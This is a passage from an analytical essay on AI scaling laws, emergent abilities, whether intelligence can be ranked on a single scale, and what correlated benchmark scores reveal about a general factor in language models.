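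The models near 0% had failed to learn the multiple-choice answer format, so this jump had little to do with the knowledge that MMLU is supposed to test. But the jump appeared in loss as well as accuracy. The models' loss on MMLU answers was clustered, while their loss on the training text varied smoothly around a single value. Models with similar training losses can therefore differ sharply in a specific ability, even when they have the same size and training data. This further qualifies the rule of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who mostly averaged over tasks.

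The experiment also fits the earlier finding that changing the data can substitute for changing the model's size. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Snell and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a task made the ability to do it emerge in smaller models. These models were large enough to learn the skill, but ordinary training text contained too few examples of it.

### Many discrete skills under a smooth loss curve

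If abilities can appear suddenly, it may seem strange that the average loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain this by assuming that prediction depends on many separate skills, each of which a network has either learned or not. The rest is much like the theory of Zou and colleagues: networks learn common skills before rare ones, and the frequency of the k-th skill falls as a power of k:

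p_k ∝ k^−(α + 1)

In the simplest version, each token requires one skill, and lacking it always costs the same amount of loss. A network that has learned the first n skills then has a loss above the irreducible level of

L_n − L_∞ ∝ n^−α

With α = 1, for example, a network with the 10 most common skills lacks the right skill for 5.8% of tokens. That falls to 3.0% with 20 skills and 1.5% with 40. Learning a skill suddenly improves predictions on the tokens that need it, but only about one token in 2,600 needs the fortieth skill, so thousands of these steps together look like a smooth curve.

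Michaud and colleagues also assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so the exponent for model size is α. The exponent for data is α/(α + 1), as in Zou and colleagues' theory. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the argument to repeated training on the same text. Repetition doesn't add new rare skills, so a larger model gains less when there is little unique text.

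Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data. They combined 500 tasks, some much more common than others, each of which required computing the parity of three particular bits in a 100-bit string. Small networks learned individual tasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the overall loss followed a power law with about the predicted exponent. This shows that overall loss can fall smoothly even when individual tasks are learned suddenly. But the researchers built discrete skills into the data, so the experiment can't show that ordinary language has the same structure.

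For ordinary text, they used the Pythia models. Across the six smallest, loss fell with model size with an exponent of 0.083, so the theory predicts that skill frequencies fall with a slope of −1.083. To estimate the real slope, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped together those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. Many of the groups corresponded to recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24.

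Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more and regard the result as encouraging. But the test is very weak, because a slope between −1.04 and −1.44 is compatible with any loss exponent from 0.04 to 0.44. That range includes both the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured and the 0.34 of Hoffmann and colleagues, so the test could hardly have contradicted the theory.

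The predicted relation between exponents is easier to refute. With the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 for parameters, the exponent for data should be 0.348/1.348, or about 0.26, but the refit gives 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. It proposes an alternative in which the two exponents are equal. This is closer to many published results, but the paper doesn't claim that it fully describes scaling either.

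Another difficulty is that most tokens don't behave like the tasks in the artificial data. Michaud and colleagues found some tokens whose loss dropped at one model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting one of these tokens takes several skills. This could be true, but with enough skills per token the theory could fit any gradual curve. They acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process, and that large networks might do something different from small ones instead of just adding skills.

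A larger test supports part of the theory. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs. A typical token's loss stayed high, dropped over a short part of training, and then stayed low. The drop for a given token came at about the same time in runs with different seeds. The drops had similar shapes when lined up, and the researchers could reconstruct how fast the average loss fell from the distribution of the drops' timing alone.

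Wang and colleagues found the same pattern across model sizes. They trained 60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each, and recorded the size at which each token's loss dropped. This seems to contradict the gradual improvement that Michaud and colleagues saw, but the method may explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss, which allows only one main drop. Their models also covered a 15-fold range of sizes, compared with more than 300-fold for the Pythia models, so a token with several widely spaced drops might show only one.

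Wang and colleagues also used the timing to speed up training. They gave extra weight to passages containing many tokens that a model was about to learn, and the model's loss on held-out text fell 11% faster. Developers can therefore use the timing to help judge what a model is ready to learn. But a drop in the loss on one token isn't the same as a new skill, because one skill can help with thousands of tokens, and a model might learn a single token by memorising a phrase.

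The assumption that skills are independent is also doubtful. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory leaves out how skills build on each other, and Michaud and colleagues list this as a limitation. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If a skill has prerequisites, its frequency alone doesn't determine when a model will learn it, because a common skill might depend on a rare one.

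Prerequisites also make it hard to distinguish adding an ability from improving old ones. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that transformers gradually build useful internal features while their performance on a task barely changes, and then suddenly master the whole task. The ability is new in that the model previously failed and now succeeds, but much of what it depends on was already there, undetected in the loss or the score.

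### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish the weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls as a power of compute, from the strong scaling hypothesis, that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as loss falls. They consider only the weak hypothesis falsifiable, but find it of little interest by itself because people care about loss only if it is connected to abilities.

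Rushing and Gomez-Lavin connect lower loss to new abilities through what they call the compression hypothesis. To predict unseen text well, a model has to find compact regularities in its training data, and researchers such as Sutskever infer that the best regularities amount to a model of the world that produced the text. Some evidence supports this. A network trained on moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board and used it to choose moves. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that researchers have done little to measure how complex a trained model's function is. Parameter count isn't a reliable measure of that complexity, since the family of functions sin(ωx) has only one parameter, ω, but an infinite VC dimension.

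The weak hypothesis is somewhat harder to falsify than they suggest. If loss stops falling, a defender can blame poor data or badly chosen training settings, and will sometimes be right. Lourie and colleagues found no visible scaling law among models of 4 to 34 million parameters when they tried only four combinations of settings per size, but they found an accurate one when they tried 256. To test the hypothesis fairly, researchers therefore have to decide in advance how much they will tune the models and what range of sizes the law should cover.

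The objection to the strong hypothesis is sound but limited. The claim that "some new ability will emerge at some larger scale" doesn't specify a scale by which the ability must appear. If the next model has no new ability, the one after it still might. Defining emergent abilities as unpredictable makes the problem worse, because an ability that was successfully predicted would then not count as emergent.

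Claims about new abilities can still be tested. The definition that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin quote from Wei and colleagues does not mention unpredictability, so one can claim that scale brings abilities that smaller models lack without claiming that those abilities are unpredictable. The theory of discrete skills suggests forecasting them by estimating how often a skill would help to predict the training text. Such forecasts are testable because they may be wrong, as the theory's exponents for data seem to be. For abilities that depend on the random seed, a forecast could give the share of runs that will succeed at each model size.

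A prediction doesn't have to name the exact ability, though Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask for this. Suppose researchers publish a list of 50 tasks on which current models perform at chance. They predict that a model trained on the same data to a stated lower loss will solve at least ten of them more than half the time. They don't need to know which ten, and the prediction fails if the model solves fewer. To guard against the mirage effect, the researchers could also commit to reporting a continuous measure for every task. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend using several metrics and registering predictions before the experiment.

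Their remaining objection is that a language model could pass such tasks without having the ability they were designed to detect. Psychologists have reasons to expect that humans and other apes can work out what others are thinking, since both live in groups where this ability is useful, and different tests of it tend to agree. Language models have no comparable history. The objection doesn't affect forecasts of task scores, because anyone can count correct answers, but it does undermine forecasts that models will come to understand other minds, unless researchers first establish that the tests measure the same thing in models as in people.

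## Whether intelligence can be ordered on one scale

Premise 5 of the argument from size to intelligence is that greater capability is more of one thing. People assume this when they rank one model above another, or say that a model has reached human level or that machine intelligence is growing exponentially. These claims don't all need the same kind of scale, and a set of task scores may be enough for some but not others.

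### Order, intervals and zero

Intelligence can be ordered on one scale only if, for any two systems, either one is more intelligent or they are equally intelligent. The comparisons must also be consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.

Ranking models by intelligence doesn't establish how far apart they are. Suppose four successive models score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on some measure, so that intelligence seems to double each time. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the scores into 0, 1, 2 and 3. The models are in the same order, but growth now looks steady. Measuring how fast intelligence is growing requires equal intervals, meaning that a difference of one point stands for the same amount anywhere on the scale. Altman's formula, which ties intelligence to the logarithm of resources, requires them too. Saying that intelligence has doubled also requires a true zero. Temperature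 in Celsius has equal intervals, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C because 0°C isn't a true zero.

IQ doesn't meet these requirements. Legg and Hutter explain in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that a modern IQ score gives a person's standing relative to a population, fitted to a bell curve with a mean of 100. An IQ of 140 therefore doesn't indicate twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70. They add that such a scale would suit machines badly, because some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population of machines would keep changing.

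### Two test scores and several rankings

Suppose system A scores 90 on one test and 40 on another, while system B scores 60 on both. Which is better depends on how one combines the scores:

| Rule | A (90, 40) | B (60, 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 65 | 60 |
| Average with weights of 1 to 3 | 52.5 | 60 |
| Square root of the product | 60 | 60 |
| Lower of the two scores | 40 | 60 |

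A has the higher weighted average whenever the first test gets more than 40% of the weight, but the scores don't determine what that weight should be.

A system C that scores 95 and 65 is better than both A and B under every rule in the table because it leads on both tests. The scores therefore give a partial order, in which some pairs have a definite ranking and others don't. The share of pairs with a definite ranking depends on how strongly benchmark scores correlate. If scores on different tests were unrelated, the chance that one of two systems wins every test would be 1/2 for two tests and 1/512 for ten. If scores always rose and fell together, every pair would have a definite ranking.

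### The linear picture

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) criticise what they call the linear model, the assumption that all intelligent beings have at least a rough place on a line from less to more intelligent. "Linear" refers to the ranking, not to the speed of progress.

Some writers find the single-scale model of intelligence in the work of Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom. In 2005, Kurzweil described "narrow AI" as software that does one job as well as a person or better, and expected it to broaden gradually until it resembled human intelligence. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a series of levels in which a machine first matches a human being, then all of humanity combined, and finally far exceeds both.

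Bostrom wrote that the AI of the time was "far below the human baseline on any reasonable metric" of general intellectual ability. This can be true without a uniquely correct scale, as long as all reasonable weightings agree. Later levels, such as human level, are harder to define because reasonable metrics can disagree about when a machine reaches them. Suppose a person scores 60 on each of two tests, and a machine improves from (50, 20) to (90, 40) and then to (95, 65). Any weighting puts the machine behind the person at first and ahead at the end. At (90, 40), however, the machine is ahead if the tests are weighted equally but behind if the second test counts three times as much as the first.

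The philosopher Susan Schneider calls machines in this middle region "savant" systems, which exceed people at some things and fall well short of them at others. She counts current chatbots among them and argues that AI could become superintelligent without ever matching a normal human's pattern of abilities. Her argument is compatible with a linear scale. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel put it, every hiker who reaches the summit passes the three-quarters mark, but they needn't take the same path. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves make the stronger claim that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarters mark.

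### The argument against a line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument has four main premises:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information.
2. A system can have a high capacity for some goals and environments and a low capacity for others.
3. There is no non-arbitrary way to divide goals and environments into types and weigh them against each other.
4. Where capacities correlate only weakly, reducing them to one number loses a great deal of information.

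The first premise is close to the definition that Legg and Hutter use, so the two sides mostly agree on what intelligence is. Someone might instead define intelligence as a hidden property that causes success at many tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any such property exists. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have several specific abilities instead of one all-purpose mechanism. They also ask why the ability to see objects in a cluttered room should belong with the ability to solve verbal puzzles.

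The second premise is clearly true. A chess program can't drive to city hall, and a self-driving car can't play chess. People can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if someone listed every type of task, assigned weights, and calculated that a system had an intelligence of 3.56, another list, about equally plausible, would give a very different number. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that intelligences can't be ranked at all. The choice of weights matters only for pairs that reasonable weights would rank differently, such as A and B, and all of them rank C above both.

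Whether the fourth premise's condition holds is an empirical question. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point to weak correlations between skills in animals and, following Gardner, in people. But Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) cites a correlation of 0.72 between the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college admissions test, which is nearly as high as the 0.76 it gives for grip strength in a person's two hands. However, the SAT doesn't test vision, grasping or most other things that brains do, and a correlation among people needn't hold among machines.

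Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using human level as a standard, because it shifts as machines improve and gives special status to what one species does well. This is an objection to marking human level on the scale, and a scale could still exist without that mark.

They argue that on a linear model, an error no human would make, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, would be enough to show that an image classifier is nowhere near our level. If intelligence has many dimensions, the error may only reveal a blind spot, as optical illusions do in people. This argument slightly overstates what a linear model implies, because under the testing formula described earlier, even a highly capable system occasionally fails an easy task. A single scale does rule out a system that reliably fails at easy tasks and reliably succeeds at much harder ones, provided that "easy" and "hard" mean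 the same for every system.

In an essay quoted by The New Atlantis, the technology writer Kevin Kelly challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel. Nobody has a metric for this. But a machine that did better than people at every task would be smarter than people in a clear sense, even if nobody could rank the animals, so Kelly goes too far when he concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

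### "Larger than a human"

A common reply to the critics is that vague concepts can still rank extreme cases. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* quotes a satirical paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which argues that no machine could be larger than a human because largeness might mean height, weight or volume. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about strength. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than the author's grandmother on any test, but there may be no answer to whether he is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but perhaps neither more nor less intelligent than Beethoven.

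The reply clearly works when one side leads on every measure, as a crane does over a person. Few comparisons of intelligence are so one-sided. AGI Friday concedes that adult humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way, so the ranking has to allow exceptions.

A partial order of intelligence can still allow quite a few comparisons. Suppose one system leads another by 30 points on 95 tasks and trails by 30 points on five. It has the higher weighted average unless the five tasks count, on average, at least 19 times as much as the others. People can therefore disagree widely about the weights and still agree on the ranking. Critics of a single scale are right that there is no complete order, but many of the comparisons people care about don't need one.

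The growth rate of intelligence, like that of size, depends on the measure used. When an object grows without changing shape, doubling its height multiplies its volume by eight, so if its height doubles every three years, its volume doubles every year. The object is growing by both measures, but neither rate is the true growth rate of its "largeness". Similarly, each generation of models might be more intelligent than the last by any reasonable standard, but "intelligence doubles every year" has no definite meaning unless the measure is specified.

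Some arguments about rapid progress avoid this problem by focusing on a specific ability. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that becomes better than people at designing chips, and so makes larger AI systems possible. This argument requires a measure of skill at chip design, but not a general scale of intelligence.

AGI Friday proposes defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the point when nobody can identify a way in which AI is less capable than people. This definition doesn't require weighting different abilities, but a single remaining weakness is enough to postpone AGI. A commenter on the essay expects some weaknesses to remain however skilled AI becomes, and systems to learn to work around them, as people do when they turn on the lights in a dark room. In that case, AI might surpass people at nearly everything important without ever meeting the definition.

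### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter tried to choose the weights on principle. In their framework, an agent π takes actions in an environment μ, which responds with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect, and no environment pays more than 1 in total. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every such environment that a computer program can describe. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest description of μ on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. An environment with K(μ) = 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with K(μ) = 20 has a weight of about one in a million.

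The limit on total reward also deals with an ambiguity about how many rounds to count. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds, the totals are 90 and 36. The explorer takes the lead only after round 640, so the ranking depends on when the totals are compared. When total reward is limited, the way each environment spreads its rewards over time already determines how much early and late success count.

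Under this definition, the chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence, because it does well in only one fairly complex environment. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward, and usually repeats them, ranks higher. Legg and Hutter say the formula allows direct comparisons "on a single scale". Once someone has chosen a reference machine, the formula gives a complete order, and the differences between scores are in units of expected reward. But nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment.

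Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. They argue that a test of intelligence should, on average, reward agents for preferring simple explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their emphasis on performance in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

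An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, so success at medicine or law would hardly affect an agent's total score, except as a sign that the agent also does well in simple environments. Legg and Hutter suggest that humans might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses.

### Changing the reference machine

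Choosing a reference machine is like choosing a programming language, since the same environment can have a short description in one and a longer description in another. Switching machines changes the length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. But each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 20-bit difference changes the weight by a factor of about a million.

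Changing the machine used to describe the environments can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A earns 0.9 in one environment and 0.4 in another, while agent B earns 0.6 in both. If the environments' descriptions take 10 and 12 bits on one machine, the weights are 4 to 1, and A's weighted average is 0.80 against 0.60 for B. If they take 14 and 11 bits on another machine, the weights are 1 to 8, and A's average falls to 0.46, below B's 0.60.

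Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking can change with the reference machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine is simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be very large if any reference machine is allowed. AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible universal intelligence when measured with its own reference machine. With a suitable choice of machine, however, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

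A simple construction shows how this can happen. Suppose an environment rewards an agent for following one fixed routine, whose first action differs from AIXI's, and gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. Suppose also that the reference machine gives this environment a one-bit description and makes every other program 20 bits longer than before. The environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have at most about a millionth. An agent that blindly follows the routine gets almost the highest possible score, and AIXI gets almost nothing.

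The result shows that "highest universal intelligence" depends on a prior choice of weights. It doesn't show that all universal measures are worthless, because nobody would choose this machine in practice. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that an agent has maximal intelligence exactly when it is the best possible agent under the same weights, and adds that this is unsurprising given the definition. A unique scale would require an independent reason to prefer one reference machine, and Leike and Hutter describe that choice as a long-standing open question.

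### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, whatever skills it already has. In simplified form, the measure is an average over a chosen set of tasks of

w × G / (P + E)

where w is the value placed on the task, G is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met, P is its relevant built-in knowledge, and E is its relevant experience. If two systems reach the same skill on equally unfamiliar tasks, and one of them needs a hundredth as much knowledge and experience, it scores a hundred times as high.

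Scaling can change a model's skill and its learning efficiency in opposite directions. A larger model trained on ten times as much text may be better at every task and yet less efficient, because its experience has grown more than its skill. Legg and Hutter argue against counting efficient use of computing resources as intelligence, since a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. But their measure does reward agents that learn quickly from data.

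Chollet's measure still depends on the choice of tasks, their values, and the target level of skill. Suppose one system reaches 70% accuracy after ten examples and never improves further, while another needs 10,000 examples but reaches 95%. The first is more efficient if the target is 70%, but it never reaches a target of 90%. It is also hard to decide how much of a language model's experience to count. A model that learns a new puzzle from ten examples looks very efficient, but much less so if its trillions of tokens of pretraining contained similar puzzles.

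### Replacing intelligence with generality

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. One reason they give is that scores on ARC, Chollet's puzzle benchmark, poorly predict which models people prefer on LMArena, where users vote on answers.

They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that a system should do well at many tasks, that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and that a real hidden property explains success. They keep only the first. They illustrate the assumptions with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first engineer trains a robot on all three sports. The second assumes that handball and badminton are representative, and builds a robot that fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" that no single representation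 can capture.

Formally, a model's generality is its average performance over tasks drawn from a distribution Q. This definition avoids the question of what intelligence is, but it makes the ranking of models depend on how Q weights the tasks. System A is more general if the two tests in the earlier example are equally likely under Q, but system B is more general if the second test is three times as likely as the first. Dhar and colleagues also argue that testing on n tasks tightens the guarantee about future performance by a factor of about √n. More tests make the estimated average over Q more reliable, but they don't determine what Q should be.

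They recognise that an average can hide important differences, since one model may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. They therefore add a second measure. Let ψ(h) be the success rate on tasks of difficulty h, and let S be the spread of success around its average difficulty:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

The new measure is 1/S, so a small spread counts as high generality. Used alone, it can rank a weaker model above a stronger one. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has S² = 1/12 and a generality of about 3.5, while a model that solves every task up to difficulty 10 has S² = 1,000/12 and a generality of about 0.11. Evaluators therefore have to report 1/S together with a measure of overall success, and with two numbers per model the order is partial again.

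The proposal is more useful to someone with a definite purpose. A hospital can choose Q to match its own work and get a complete ranking of models for that purpose, without settling which model is more intelligent. A software company that does the same may get a different ranking.

### Monitoring training runs and serving models

An overall success rate can depend heavily on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that coding agents completed 79% of research tasks without human help when the work was monitoring training runs, and 25% when it was writing code that serves models to users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that these figures cover 1 August to 18 October.

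If those were the only two kinds of task and monitoring made up 30% of them, the agents' overall success rate would be 41%. If researchers raised monitoring's share to 60%, the rate would rise to 57% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI reports that success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, but it similarly warns that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents to do.

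A system with a single level of ability does better at easy tasks than at hard ones, so the gap between 79% and 25% is not by itself evidence against a single scale, though it is sometimes taken as such. The testing formula, with a slope of 1, gives this gap if writing the serving code is 2.4 units more difficult than monitoring. The results would count against a single scale only if two systems ranked differently on the two tasks, with one better at monitoring and the other at serving code.

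Such a reversal occurred with Olmo Hybrid, which after post-training scored higher than a transformer of about the same size on MMLU but only half as high on the AIME mathematics competition. Reversals also occur between people and machines. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* notes that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and also describes a school problem about picking 44, 58 and then 88 kiwis. Several models did much worse on problems of this kind when the text included an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis were small. A person who could solve Olympiad problems would rarely be misled by such a remark, so the human order of difficulty did not apply to those models, though newer ones may well ignore the remark.

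Performance on even a single task can have more than one dimension. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* assesses 15 agents on two benchmarks, using twelve metrics for consistency, predictability, robustness and safety. It finds that recent gains in capability have brought only small improvements in reliability. Suppose two agents both succeed half the time, but one always solves the same half of the tasks and the other has a 50% chance on every attempt at any task. With five attempts per task and a way to check the answers, the inconsistent agent solves 97% of the tasks, while the consistent one still solves 50%. Someone who can't check the answers but knows which tasks the consistent agent can do would be better off with that agent.

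## What correlated benchmark scores show

Different benchmarks usually rank the same models in a fairly similar order. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared pairs of benchmarks by rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks order the models identically and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories.

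People draw three conclusions from such figures. The most modest is that scores move together, which is just what a high correlation means. A bolder one is that a single index computed from some of a model's scores predicts its other scores well. The boldest is that one underlying ability causes all the scores. Of the three, this comes closest to premise 5 of the argument from size to intelligence.

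### How one component can dominate a set of tests

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability, g, explains this. In people, the first principal component usually accounts for 40–60% of the variance in test scores (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*).

To calculate such a figure for models, researchers first rescale each test so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1. The correlation between two tests is then the average product of each model's two scores. A correlation matrix lists this value for every pair of tests. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, with weights whose squares add up to 1. Its share of the total variance is its variance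 divided by the number of tests.

Suppose there are five tests, and a model's score on each is its scale, with a variance of 4, plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Any two tests share 4 of their 5 units of variance, so they correlate at 0.8. All five tests are alike, so the first component weights them equally, and after rescaling

variance of the first component = (5 + 20 × 0.8)/5 = 4.2

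share = 4.2/5 = 84%

The other four components each account for 4% of the variance. Someone who saw only the scores would find a very strong general factor. But among models of equal scale, only the noise differs, so the correlation between any two tests is zero, and the general factor doesn't help in choosing between two such models.

Factor analysis is a related method that separates what tests share from what is specific to each:

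score = loading × factor + specific part

In the example, the factor accounts for 80% of the variance of each test, and noise accounts for the other 20%. The first component's 84% is slightly higher because a weighted sum of scores includes some of their noise. The factor also accounts for 100% of the common variance, which is the variance that the tests share. Studies report percentages of both total and common variance, and the two aren't comparable.

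### Correlation without a general ability

In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of mental processes, none of which is a general ability. Suppose there are 100 small, independent processes, and each test uses 80 of them chosen at random. Two tests then share 64 processes on average. If every process counts equally, the tests correlate at about 64/80, or 0.8, the same as before. With 20 such tests, the first component would still account for about 81% of the variance, although only about one of the 100 processes would contribute to every test.

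A third explanation, mutualism, is that separate abilities help each other develop. Krakauer therefore distinguishes g as a statistical regularity from g as a cause. The regularity is well established in people, but all three explanations can account for it, so we can't tell from the correlation matrix which one is right.

Language models' scores may also correlate because a larger training budget, better data or a newer training method can improve many of them at once, or because developers work on many benchmarks at the same time. Researchers have tried to separate these influences by removing the effect of model size or release date and checking how much correlation remains.

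### Removing the effect of model size

In an early study of this kind, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025). The models' scores on 12 tests had a mean correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Parameter count explained about a quarter of the differences in that factor, with diminishing returns to size.

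Kearns used a later version of the same leaderboard, with 4,395 models and 19 groups of multiple-choice questions that tested skills such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and parameter count explained 47% of the variation in that factor. When Kearns fitted a curve relating each score to parameter count and subtracted it, the mean correlation between scores fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

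The correlation fell much less than in the five-test example, where removing scale left no correlation. But parameter count is an imperfect measure of scale, as Chinchilla and Gopher illustrate. If a single common cause produced the correlation of 0.64, removing 48% of that cause's variance would lower it to 0.48. That 48% is close to the 47% of the general factor that parameter count explained. As a rough estimate, parameter count accounts for half of what these tests have in common. The rest could come from the amount and quality of training data, from post-training, or from an ability that varies between models of the same size.

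Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is an illusion that only reflects model size. Kearns built a "structured capabilities" model in which size influences several factors and the factors influence scores along an S-shaped curve. In this model, the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. However, a version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of curve broke up the factor.

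The structured model also predicted scores on held-out tasks with a lower average error than a principal-components method (1.16 against 1.47). Its error was lower on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was far from statistically significant, and one task accounted for about 70% of it. Kearns kept the near-duplicate models that Ilić and Gignac had removed, so the sample contains less independent information than 4,395 distinct models would.

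Even if the general factor matched size perfectly, it could still be a real ability. Scaling might work by increasing one general ability, which then raises every score. Models of equal size would have equal ability, and their scores would be uncorrelated after adjusting for size, as in the example, because the adjustment also removes any differences in ability that size produces. Such adjustments can show whether models of the same size still differ in some general way, but not how size improves the scores.

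### Removing the effect of release date

Companies often don't publish the parameter counts of their best models, so some researchers adjust for release date instead. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had scores on all five main benchmarks, and among these the first component explained 90% of the variance. After Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from each benchmark, it still explained 77% of the remaining variance, and every pair of benchmarks remained positively correlated. So in this small sample, the general improvement of models over time doesn't fully explain the correlation.

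Krakauer also divided the models into periods, using four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the decline as specialisation. In this account, developers at first all relied on larger models and more data, and their models improved at everything together. Reasoning models, tools and specialised training then weakened the correlations between benchmark scores.

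The fall from 92% to 64% is very weak evidence for this. The last group has only four models, so the analysis can find at most three components, and adding or removing one model could change the result completely. Krakauer acknowledges that this group is too small for a significance test. In the groups large enough to test, only the first component was significant. The two middle periods give a somewhat better comparison. The first component's share of the variance in five benchmarks fell from 92% to 77% between them, but each period has only seven models.

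A narrower range of models could also produce the decline. If the variance of scale in the five-test example falls from 4 to 1, the correlation drops from 0.8 to 0.5 and the first component's share from 84% to 60%. The models are closer in scale, so noise makes up more of the differences between their scores, even though the tests work the same way. Scores that bunch near the top of a benchmark have a similar effect, and Krakauer notes that several of the benchmarks were approaching their ceilings.

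Krakauer also argues that subtracting the first component reveals specialisation. Seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks then turned negative, with a mean of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as models trading one skill for another. But subtracting the first component automatically creates negative correlations, because what remains has to cancel out across the tests. In the five-test example, which has no trade-offs, every remaining correlation is exactly −0.25. The pattern of the correlations is more informative than their average. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and short programming problems, so there may be two smaller groups of related skills.

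### One index or several factors

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used newer models and fixed the hypotheses before the analysis. The data came from a leaderboard that listed 421 configurations on 6 July 2026, each a model at one reasoning setting. Only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid or practical work. The mean correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79% of the variance.

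Zhu used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. This method compares each component's eigenvalue, which is its variance, with a threshold from random data of the same shape. The first component had an eigenvalue of 9.53, far above its threshold of 1.79, but the second had only 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. By this test, the benchmarks have one factor, and the benchmarks that imitate work do not form a separate one.

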